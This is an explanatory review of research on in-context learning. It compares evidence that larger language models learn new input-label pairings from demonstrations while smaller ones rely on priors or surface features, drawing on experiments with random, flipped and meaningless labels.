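# Whether larger language models abstract patterns from in-context examples where smaller ones match surface features

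## In-context learning and what a model can take from its examples

In-context learning gets a language model to do a task by putting examples of the task in its input, without changing the model itself. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set in training. The text a user supplies is the prompt. For in-context learning, the prompt contains a few demonstrations, each an input with its label, followed by the query, a new input without a label. Researchers take the model's prediction of what comes next as its answer.

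A person can use a language model to classify film reviews by typing out four of them, labelling each "positive" or "negative", adding a fifth without a label, and reading the model's next word as the answer. Fine-tuning, the older method, typically adjusts the model's weights to fit thousands of labelled reviews, and has to be repeated for each new task.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, write the demonstrations as a sequence D = (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ), where each x is an input and each y its label. A prompt with k demonstrations is called a "k-shot" prompt. For a query x, the model's answer comes from the probabilities p(y | D, x), which its weights determine. Answering the query doesn't change the weights, so the demonstrations affect the answer only as text the model conditions on. That text shows the format of an answer, the set of possible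 labels, the kind of input to expect, and which label goes with each input.

Examples in a prompt often improve a model's answers, and they tend to help large models more than small ones. Researchers disagree about why. One claim is that small models match surface features of the examples or rely on associations learned in training, while larger models infer the pattern the examples share.

### The GPT-3 results

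Much of the research on this question goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in plain language, one-shot prompts added a single demonstration, and few-shot prompts included as many demonstrations as would fit, typically between 10 and 100.

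Across 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy, zero-shot results rose steadily with model size and few-shot results rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the aggregate as a rigorous benchmark. The smallest and largest models' scores on a few of the tasks, in per cent, give a better idea of the results that make up the aggregate.

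| Task | Demonstrations | 125M, zero-shot | 125M, few-shot | 175B, zero-shot | 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language-understanding tasks) | 32 per task | 40.6 | 50.2 | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15 | 42.7 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Symbol insertion (removing stray characters from a word) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 67.2 |

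On SuperGLUE, the demonstrations added 9.6 points to the smallest model's score and 15 to the largest's. TriviaQA, by contrast, tests knowledge, and a demonstration does not normally contain the answer to the next question, so most of the rise from 7% to 71% must come from what the larger model learned in training. The examples added about seven points to the larger model's score.

In LAMBADA, the missing word always ends a sentence. Brown and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank examples to convey that exactly one word belonged there. This format raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten points but lowered the smallest model's by about twenty.

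Symbol insertion is the task that comes closest to requiring a model to learn something new. The model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 rarely managed this from an instruction alone, but it reached 45% after one demonstration and 67% after a hundred. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got no higher than 27%. Such puzzles are unlikely to turn up in ordinary text, and Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 seemed to learn to solve them from the prompt, though they could not confirm it.

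Accuracy stayed near chance on some tasks. WiC requires a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored 49.4% on it with 32 demonstrations, where guessing gives 50%. On ANLI, a set of difficult problems about whether one sentence follows from another, every model smaller than GPT-3 stayed at about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers. GPT-3 reached 40% on the last of the three rounds. None of the eight models reached 1% at recovering words spelled backwards.

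These results are from 2020 and do not show what size a current model needs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters, and the threshold has kept falling as methods improve. That figure is rough even for 2020, since the 125-million-parameter model already did better on SuperGLUE when given demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues also could not settle the central question of whether GPT-3 learned a task "from scratch" from the prompt or recognised one from its training. They suspected that the answer varied by task. GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words mostly from the prompt, but it must have learned to translate during training.

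### Two rules that fit the same examples

A score measures how many answers are right, and a model can get them right in more than one way. For example, a moderator who wants a model to remove threats from a website might write a prompt with four labelled posts and a fifth for the model to label.

| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| "I will kill you if you come back here." | remove |
| "Tell Marco I am going to kill him tonight." | remove |
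| "I will save you a seat if you come back here." | keep |
| "Tell Marco I am going to call him tonight." | keep |
| "This heat is going to kill me." | ? |

Two rules explain the four labels equally well. One depends on wording and removes any post that contains "kill". The other depends on meaning and removes any post that threatens to hurt someone. Each removed post closely resembles one that was kept, so neither the use of "I" nor the mention of Marco can explain the labels. The fifth post contains "kill" but threatens nobody, so the word rule would remove it and the threat rule would keep it. The rules would also disagree about a post such as "I know where you park and I am bringing a bat", which is a real threat that the word rule would keep.

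Now suppose the moderator checks two models on 100 real posts, and the two rules agree on 95 of them. A model that applied the threat rule perfectly would score 100, and one that only looked for "kill" would score 95. If the smaller model scores 80 and the larger one 95, the larger model may have a better grasp of what a threat is, or it may just look for "kill" more consistently. Only the five posts on which the rules disagree could help distinguish these explanations, and an overall score doesn't show how the model did on those posts.

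Even the answer "keep" on the fifth post would not show that the model had abstracted a pattern from the four examples. A person who had never seen them would probably keep that post too, because a complaint about the weather is harmless and the ordinary meanings of "keep" and "remove" suggest what a moderator wants. A model can likewise answer from what it learned in training, without using how the examples pair posts with labels.

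The word "kill" in this prompt is a surface feature, a property of an input's wording or appearance that can go with a label without defining it. It is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the examples but not in the cases that matter. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the task's designer intended. If the moderator's policy had banned the word itself, looking for "kill" would have been correct. A model's semantic prior is its tendency, before it sees any examples, to give an input a particular label because of the ordinary meanings of the input and the label. Priors can be hard to remove. When Pan and colleagues replaced meaningful labels with numbers, they found that models still tended to associate "0" with "negative", so they randomly reassigned the numbers to labels for every prompt.

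Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with 16 demonstrations in which two features always predicted the same label. They then tested the models on 1,200 items in which the two features predicted opposite labels. Each answer matched one feature or the other, so a model with no preference would match each about half the time. With film and restaurant reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment over features such as length or the presence of the word "food". With online comments, Si and colleagues set toxicity against features such as length, capital letters or the religion a comment mentioned, and found no clear preference in either version. A moderator therefore could not rely on either version to label comments by toxicity when the demonstrations also fit another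 feature.

Better examples help a model pick up the intended feature, but less than one might expect. Si and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with items that fitted only the feature they intended. On average, agreement with that feature rose by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the intended feature, to between about 52% and 69%. A learner that drew the logical conclusion from those prompts would have reached 100%.

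The more recent *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests how models reach their answers, separately from their accuracy. In its prompts, copying a nearby demonstration leads to one answer, while combining information from across the prompt leads to another, which is consistent with the rule. Of 17 models, about a third favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the rule-consistent answer. The rule-consistent models also tended to be more accurate, so accuracy is some evidence of how a model reaches its answers, but neither high nor low accuracy is conclusive. In models followed through training, the relevant parts of the prompt began to outweigh conflicting examples long before accuracy rose above chance.

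### Scale, capability and instruction tuning

Scale means the number of parameters in a model and, in studies that also vary them, the computing power and data used in training. Capability means how well a model performs generally. It usually rises with scale, but it also depends on how developers trained the model and on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The eight models of 2020 all processed the same amount of text, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes, which models from different companies or years seldom do.

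Base and instruction-tuned models can also treat the same demonstrations very differently. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, in some cases with human feedback on its answers. Si and colleagues found that when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, or to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage, base GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap between the two texts, while the instruction-tuned version tended to follow the meaning. The versions also differed in their original training data, so the tuning may not explain the whole difference.

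*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared models that differed in size and tuning. Each test sentence had two features that might explain its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The models saw up to 20 labelled examples, which together made clear which feature determined the label. Among OpenAI's base models, the mid-sized curie reliably beat davinci, the largest. Training with human feedback made the curie-sized model worse and the davinci-sized model much better, and the best tuned model outperformed the human participants. Greater size therefore appeared to hurt performance among the base models but help it a great deal among the tuned ones.

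### The rival views

There are four views of what models take from demonstrations, and more than one could be true. The first and most modest is that examples mainly call up a task the model already knows from training. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition and found that it changes little with model size. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, argue from experiments with swapped labels that large enough models also learn new pairings of inputs and labels, including pairings that contradict their priors. A third view is that larger models infer the rule or relation behind the examples and can apply it to cases that resemble none of them. The fourth, based on experiments that plant a shortcut among the demonstrations, is that larger models also pick up more misleading cues. On this view, a larger model that can find the threat in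 the moderator's four posts is also better able to pick up on the word "kill".

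## The view that examples mainly call up a task the model already knows

If demonstrations mostly help a model recognise a task, it should hardly matter which label goes with which example. A prompt full of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" indicates sentiment classification even if the labels are random. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran roughly this experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, and their result is still the best-known evidence for the view.

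### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from one with 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations. They ran each model with two methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The "direct" method picks the label that the model rates most probable given the input. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the input most probable according to the model. They ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets because of limited resources.

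Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The drop was similar in small and large models. Some random labels are right by chance, about half when there are two possible labels, so Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations with only wrong labels on nine of the datasets. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. In multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain from correctly labeled demonstrations.

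Other changes to the prompt reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated news sentences lowered most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but hardly at all with the channel method. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, without pairing them, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. The extreme case was MetaICL, a small model with extra training on tasks presented as demonstrations. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification when the prompt paired random news sentences with random labels from the right set.

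Min and colleagues concluded that a model has already learned in training to associate a favourable review with the word "positive", and that demonstrations help it find this ability. They wrote that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from prompts, if learning means capturing the pairing of inputs and labels in the prompt. They allowed that adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format is also learning in a looser sense. They also inferred that in-context learning may not work for a task whose pairing the model has not already captured, a prediction that others could test.

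### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues had already put a similar idea into mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how it continues. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the document's concept, and Xie and colleagues argue that it also infers the concept behind the examples in a prompt.

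For a prompt with demonstrations D and query x, and with θ standing for a concept or task, the probability of an answer y is

p(y | D, x) = Σ_θ p(y | D, x, θ) · p(θ | D, x)

Xie and colleagues use an integral to allow for concepts that vary continuously. The first factor is the probability of the answer if θ is the task. The second is the weight on that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to p(D, x | θ) · p(θ), the probability of the prompt under the task times how common the task was in training. The prediction is therefore an average over known tasks, and the prompt changes only their weights.

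Suppose a model can do two tasks with film reviews, judging the sentiment and naming the genre, and starts with equal weight on each. In the sentiment task, the correct label has a probability of 0.8 and the opposite label 0.1. In the genre task, "positive" and "negative" are both unlikely answers, with a probability of 0.01 each. The reviews are equally likely in both tasks. A correctly labelled demonstration is then 80 times as probable under sentiment as under genre, and a wrongly labelled one is still 10 times as probable.

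| Demonstrations | Weight on sentiment | Probability of "positive" for a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| One with the correct label | 80/81 = 0.988 | 0.790 |
| One with the wrong label | 10/11 = 0.909 | 0.728 |
| One of each | 800/801 = 0.999 | 0.799 |

The last column comes from the formula, which with no demonstrations gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01. Adding a single demonstration with a wrong label nearly doubles the probability of the right answer, because it still shows that the labels concern sentiment. Min and colleagues found this pattern, and here it arises without any learning of which label goes with which review.

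Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weight settles on the right task θ* as the number of demonstrations n grows. For each rival task they take the average log-ratio per demonstration,

r_n(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(D, x | θ) / p(D, x | θ*) ]

The rival's share of the sum includes a factor of exp(n · r_n(θ)), which shrinks towards zero as n grows if r_n(θ) settles below zero. For that to happen, each demonstration has to give more information about the task than the unnatural jumps between unrelated examples take away. The proof also assumes that the right task is in the training distribution, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

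They then trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text, as expected if the model can only select among tasks it learned in training.

Size also seemed to help, even between models that predicted their training text equally well. A 12-layer transformer reached 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, but the error margins overlap, and with a larger vocabulary both reached about 98%. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% on the first test with a quarter of the larger transformer's parameters.

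### Where the pairing does matter

The average drop in Min and colleagues' results is small, but the effect varies widely between tasks. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of that share. They call the slope of the line the sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets in their set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 percentage points. On individual datasets, sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for hate speech.

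Their set-up differed from one of Min and colleagues' in ways that look minor. They used the direct method instead of the channel method, accuracy instead of an F1 score (which gives rare labels more weight), and all 17 datasets instead of five. The direct method explains some of the difference, since switching to the channel method lowered sensitivity. More fundamentally, the tasks with low sensitivity tended to be those on which the model hardly beat chance. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when it is already near chance, so averaging these tasks with the others makes labels look less important than they are.

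Yoo and colleagues also compared five models from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters. Sensitivity to the labels rose with size up to 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels continued to improve. The researchers had thought that larger models might depend less on the labels because they could draw on more prior knowledge. In a further test on eight datasets, they consistently replaced each label with a letter, number or random word. The models did better with these replacements than with ordinary labels assigned at random. A label such as "B" gives almost no information about the task, so the consistent pairing must have helped.

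Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, returned to random labels with larger models. They tested models from the LLaMa and Falcon families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks and with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt. Besides accuracy, which depends only on which label the model ranks first, they measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Log-likelihood can fall substantially before the top answer changes.

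Random labels lowered the log-likelihood in almost every case where the model could do the task at all. For LLaMa-2-70B, the largest of the LLaMa-2 models, they did so on all nine tasks. On film-review sentiment the log-likelihood fell by 0.51, which means the typical probability was about 40% lower. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed this because they didn't measure probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models may have been close to guessing. Random labels do more damage as the number of demonstrations grows, and larger models react more strongly to them, as Pan and colleagues also found.

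A second experiment tests the prediction that in-context learning fails for new pairings. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. Training may have taught a model what authorship identification is, but not which of these two people writes in which style, so recognising the task is not enough to get the answers right. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size.

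### Flipped labels as a test of the prior

Flipped labels follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn from the examples, though it contradicts the model's prior associations. Random labels have no such pattern. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) specifies that answers are scored against the ordinary labels when the examples' labels are random, and against the reversed labels when they are flipped.

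Under the Bayesian formula, a few flipped demonstrations can overcome a strong initial preference for ordinary sentiment. Suppose a model starts with 99% of the weight on ordinary sentiment and 1% on reversed sentiment. With the earlier probabilities, each flipped demonstration is eight times as probable under the reversed task. After two of them the weights are about 61% and 39%, and after four the reversed task has 98%. Even if the initial odds against the reversed task were a million to one, seven flipped demonstrations would make it the more probable task. But if the model has no reversed task in its repertoire, that task's starting weight is zero and no number of demonstrations can raise it.

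Real models fall somewhere in between. Kossen and colleagues found that large models learned to give the flipped label more often than chance, but remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off as more demonstrations were added. Telling the models about the flip in the prompt helped at first but then made no difference. When the labels were "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment about equally easily, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. This suggests that the labels' prior meaning holds the models back on flipped labels.

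Kossen and colleagues concluded that in-context examples cannot fully overcome preferences from training. Their evidence is a plateau within the prompt lengths of 2023, so "cannot" may be too strong. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did eventually flip its labels for financial news, although it needed many more demonstrations than it did to take on a persona. A mathematical model of belief updating predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone did very badly at deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point when "yes" and "no" were swapped. Fine-tuning did significantly better.

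Some evidence also suggests that models do not weigh examples as a Bayesian learner should. If the order of the examples carries no information, shuffling them should not change the answer. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped demonstrations and found that the answers leaned towards whichever kind came last. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property, which says that a learner's present prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises their finding as showing that language models violate this property. These results count against exact Bayesian calculation, but a model could still select among known tasks in a rougher way.

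Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, raises a different objection. In six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on cases with the opposite label fell to 12% or below when all eight demonstrations had the same label. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". Liu argues that nonsense labels correspond to no known task, so a Bayesian learner should have fallen back on the meaning of the input. This argument is not decisive, because a model could easily have learned from ordinary text that lists tend to reuse the same few words. Liu's test with four animal labels is stronger evidence against the idea that the pairing of inputs with labels hardly matters, since random labels reduced accuracy from between 78% and 92% to between 45% and 73%.

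### Flipped labels in small models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for the power of the prior, which is that small models cannot flip their labels at all. The study tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight demonstrations, with either correct or flipped labels. In tasks with three or four labels, flipping moved each label one place along in a cycle.

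The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. Krishna Kumar describes this rate as correctness under the flipped meaning, but the formula gives the share of answers that equal both the true label y* and its flipped version φ(y*). For a favourable review, y* is "POS" and φ(y*) is "NEG", and no answer can be both. A model would score zero whether it flipped every label perfectly or ignored the demonstrations, so the result follows from the definition and is not a finding about small models.

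The accuracy figures are still informative, however. The table below gives accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, always measured against the true labels. Because there are only two labels and Krishna Kumar excluded unusable answers, every answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one.

| Model | Accuracy, 8 correct labels | Accuracy, 1 flipped label | Accuracy, 8 flipped labels | Answers following the flip, 8 flipped labels |
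|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
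| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |

The tuned Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 47.4%, roughly halfway between the level expected if the flipped labels had no effect (near 92.5%) and the level expected if it applied them as reliably as ordinary ones (about 7.5%). A score so close to 50% could also mean the model was guessing, but the base version fell to 37.4%, so most of its answers followed the flip. Its accuracy was still dropping steeply, from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations, and eight may not be enough to show where it would stop. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment in the ordinary way, so a model had to go against that instruction to follow the demonstrations.

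With more than two labels, the models' answers look more confused. On news topics, eight flipped demonstrations cut the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the flipped label. About 35% matched neither the correct label nor the flipped one. The demonstrations disrupted the model's usual answers without teaching it the new labeling scheme.

Krishna Kumar also notes that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer with correctly labelled demonstrations as without demonstrations on 89.8% of the SST-2 sentences, and takes this as a sign that demonstrations refine existing behaviour. However, the model's high accuracy in both conditions guarantees much of that agreement. It was right on 90.4% of the sentences without demonstrations and 92.5% with them, so it must have given the same correct answer in both conditions on at least 82.9%.

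Better support for the recognition view comes from a task in which the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.6% from the instruction alone, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled examples, and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels were flipped. As in the sentiment example above, the flipped examples gave most of the benefit of correct ones. Some of that benefit may have come from correcting the model's overuse of one label, since 40.6% is worse than random guessing.

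Other studies also find that small models can follow flipped labels on some tasks. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, two models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels when the task depended on understanding the given text. Wei and colleagues generally found that flipped labels changed the answers of large models and not of small ones, but even small models' accuracy dropped on a task about whether sentences are subjective. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for such partial effects. They separated a model's preference for one label over another into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the label words. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the two parts were about equally strong, so flipped labels nearly cancelled the preference.

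## The view that larger models learn new pairings of inputs and labels

Two studies from 2023 found that large models often learn from in-context examples whose labels contradict their ordinary meaning or have no relevant meaning, while small models mostly fail. If the examples only called up tasks a model already knew, models of any size should fail in these cases. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override associations from training, and Pan and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn a new pairing of inputs and labels comes with size.

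### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. OpenAI made GPT-3, InstructGPT (tuned to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on computer code). Google made PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. The seven tasks included judging sentiment, telling subjective from objective sentences, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations per class, and the researchers used 100 test items per dataset.

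The flipped-label test excluded the one task with more than two labels and swapped the labels on a growing share of the demonstrations. Answers were still scored against the ordinary labels, so low accuracy means that a model is following the demonstrations. A model that is right 90% of the time with ordinary labels would score 10% if it reversed every answer, and still about 90% if it ignored the swapped labels. A score near 50% could mean that the model was guessing.

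As with random labels, a weak model's score can fall only slightly. A model that scores 55% with ordinary labels would still score 45% if it reversed every answer.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual fall was about 84% of that drop. (A summary on Google's research blog attributes this fall to a Codex model, code-davinci-002.) PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed above 50%, which fits what Min and colleagues found with random labels. The text-davinci-002 figures average about 600 answers and have a margin of error of roughly three points, so chance cannot explain the fall. On a single dataset of 100 items, the margin is closer to ten points, so comparisons between models on one task are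 much less reliable.

Whether size made the difference is less clear. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed their order from smallest to largest. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues counted all of them as "small" because they behaved alike, even though davinci has an estimated 175 billion parameters, so the contrast between small and large models is partly a matter of definition. Davinci's accuracy may have had little room to fall, since on two of the tasks it was no better than chance even with ordinary labels. The cleanest comparison is among the three PaLM models, which had the same training data and differed only in size.

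Kossen and colleagues write that their results support neither half of the contrast between small and large models. In their tests, small models also responded to flipped labels, and large ones never became as certain of them as of ordinary labels. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues looked for accuracy below 50%, which only requires a model to give the flipped label more than half the time. A model could easily do that without meeting Kossen and colleagues' further requirement that it become as confident as it is with ordinary labels.

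Results from newer models give some support to the idea that size matters. Krishna Kumar reported no sign that larger models between 1 and 12 billion parameters are better at overriding labels, but the accuracy figures for the three Gemma 3 models suggest that flipped labels affect the largest one more. Replacing eight correct demonstrations with eight flipped ones lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than that of the two smaller models on six of the eight tasks. The effect did not grow steadily with size, since the 4-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the 1-billion-parameter one on five tasks, including both sets of film reviews.

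Following flipped labels is also not always desirable. Wei and colleagues treat it as a sign of learning, but someone who mislabelled a few examples by accident might call it distraction.

### Labels without meaning

In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "bar" for favourable reviews and "foo" for unfavourable ones. These label words don't help a model, so it has to use the pairing in the demonstrations to do better than guessing, though it has no prior to override. Even the models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters that Liu tested pick up whatever words fill the label position, so answering "foo" or "bar" does not by itself show that a model has learned the pairing.

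Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when meaningless labels replaced meaningful ones, and they gained less from extra demonstrations. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's 8- and 62-billion-parameter models stayed near chance with eight demonstrations per class, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. The size a model needs depends on the task, since even small models could beat chance with few demonstrations on easier tasks such as film-review sentiment.

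A model that fails to follow flipped labels may still be able to learn from examples. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, scored 74 points higher with the labels "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels, where a correct answer was one that matched the demonstrations. It could evidently learn which label went with which reviews, but not when that meant labelling a good review "negative".

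The study's most direct evidence on surface matching comes from a small side experiment. Wei and colleagues took the demonstrations from one set of film reviews and the test items from another, again with meaningless labels. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four InstructGPT models in their assumed order of size. SST-2 is the set of film-review sentences from the previous section, and RT is a set of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

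| Demonstrations | Test items | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | RT | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| RT | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The first and last rows are the fairest comparison because they share a source of test items. Changing only the source of the demonstrations lowered the scores of the two smaller models by 36 and 30 points, and those of the two larger models by 4 and 1 points. These results fit the idea that small models depend on a close resemblance between the query and the demonstrations, while large models depend on the sentiment they share. But the results come from one pair of datasets, with 100 test items per score and models of unknown size.

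The smallest Codex model got worse at learning meaningless labels on all three tasks tested when the prompt introduced each example with terms that suited the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The largest was hardly affected. Wei and colleagues suggest that such words make small models more likely to rely on their priors.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan and colleagues tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. By their definition, a model that only recognises a task takes no notice of which label goes with which input:

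p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

In task learning, a model picks up a new mapping from the pairs of inputs and labels in its prompt, while in task recognition its prediction depends on the inputs and the labels only as two separate collections. Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt to tell the two apart.

| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | Wording of the prompt | Intended to measure |
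|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD | Correct | Describes the task | Recognition and learning together |
| RANDOM | Ordinary labels assigned at random | Describes the task | Recognition |
| ABSTRACT | Numbers, letters or symbols, consistently assigned | Gives no hint of the task | Learning |

The experiments used 16 classification datasets and three model families (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). The smallest models had 350 million parameters and the largest, davinci, had 175 billion. Prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations in total.

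With random labels, average accuracy was about the same at every model size and with any number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and extra demonstrations hardly helped. Large models kept improving as demonstrations were added, and with 32 the largest scored well above their random-label accuracy. Davinci and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct, ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA model did not reach its ordinary-label accuracy. Size and extra demonstrations helped less on tasks about the relation between two sentences than on sentiment tasks.

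The rise with abstract labels is good evidence that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels. The flat line with random labels is weaker evidence that recognition does not improve with size, because two opposite effects could cancel out. Larger models might recognise tasks better but also be more easily misled by random labels, as Kossen and colleagues found.

The two studies also disagree about davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that it learned abstract labels well, which supports the claim about scale. In Wei and colleagues' tests it was an exception. It was the largest GPT-3 model, yet on many tasks it lost the most accuracy when the labels became meaningless, and they could not explain why. Both studies gave it 32 demonstrations for tasks with two labels, but with different prompts and a different mix of datasets. Both also used small test sets.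 Wei and colleagues used 100 items per dataset, while Pan and colleagues used 150 for GPT-3 and 1,350 for the open models.

### The effect of instruction tuning

In Wei and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning helped models learn meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow flipped ones. With meaningless labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter PaLM beat the untuned one by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. With flipped labels, the tuned models never fell below chance, even at the largest size. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning improves the learning of new pairings but strengthens reliance on priors even more.

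Tuning does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and followed them well. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell what else differed between the two. Krishna Kumar's results for Llama 3.1 8B are also mixed. Flipped demonstrations lowered the base version's accuracy more than the tuned version's on five tasks, and less on the other three.

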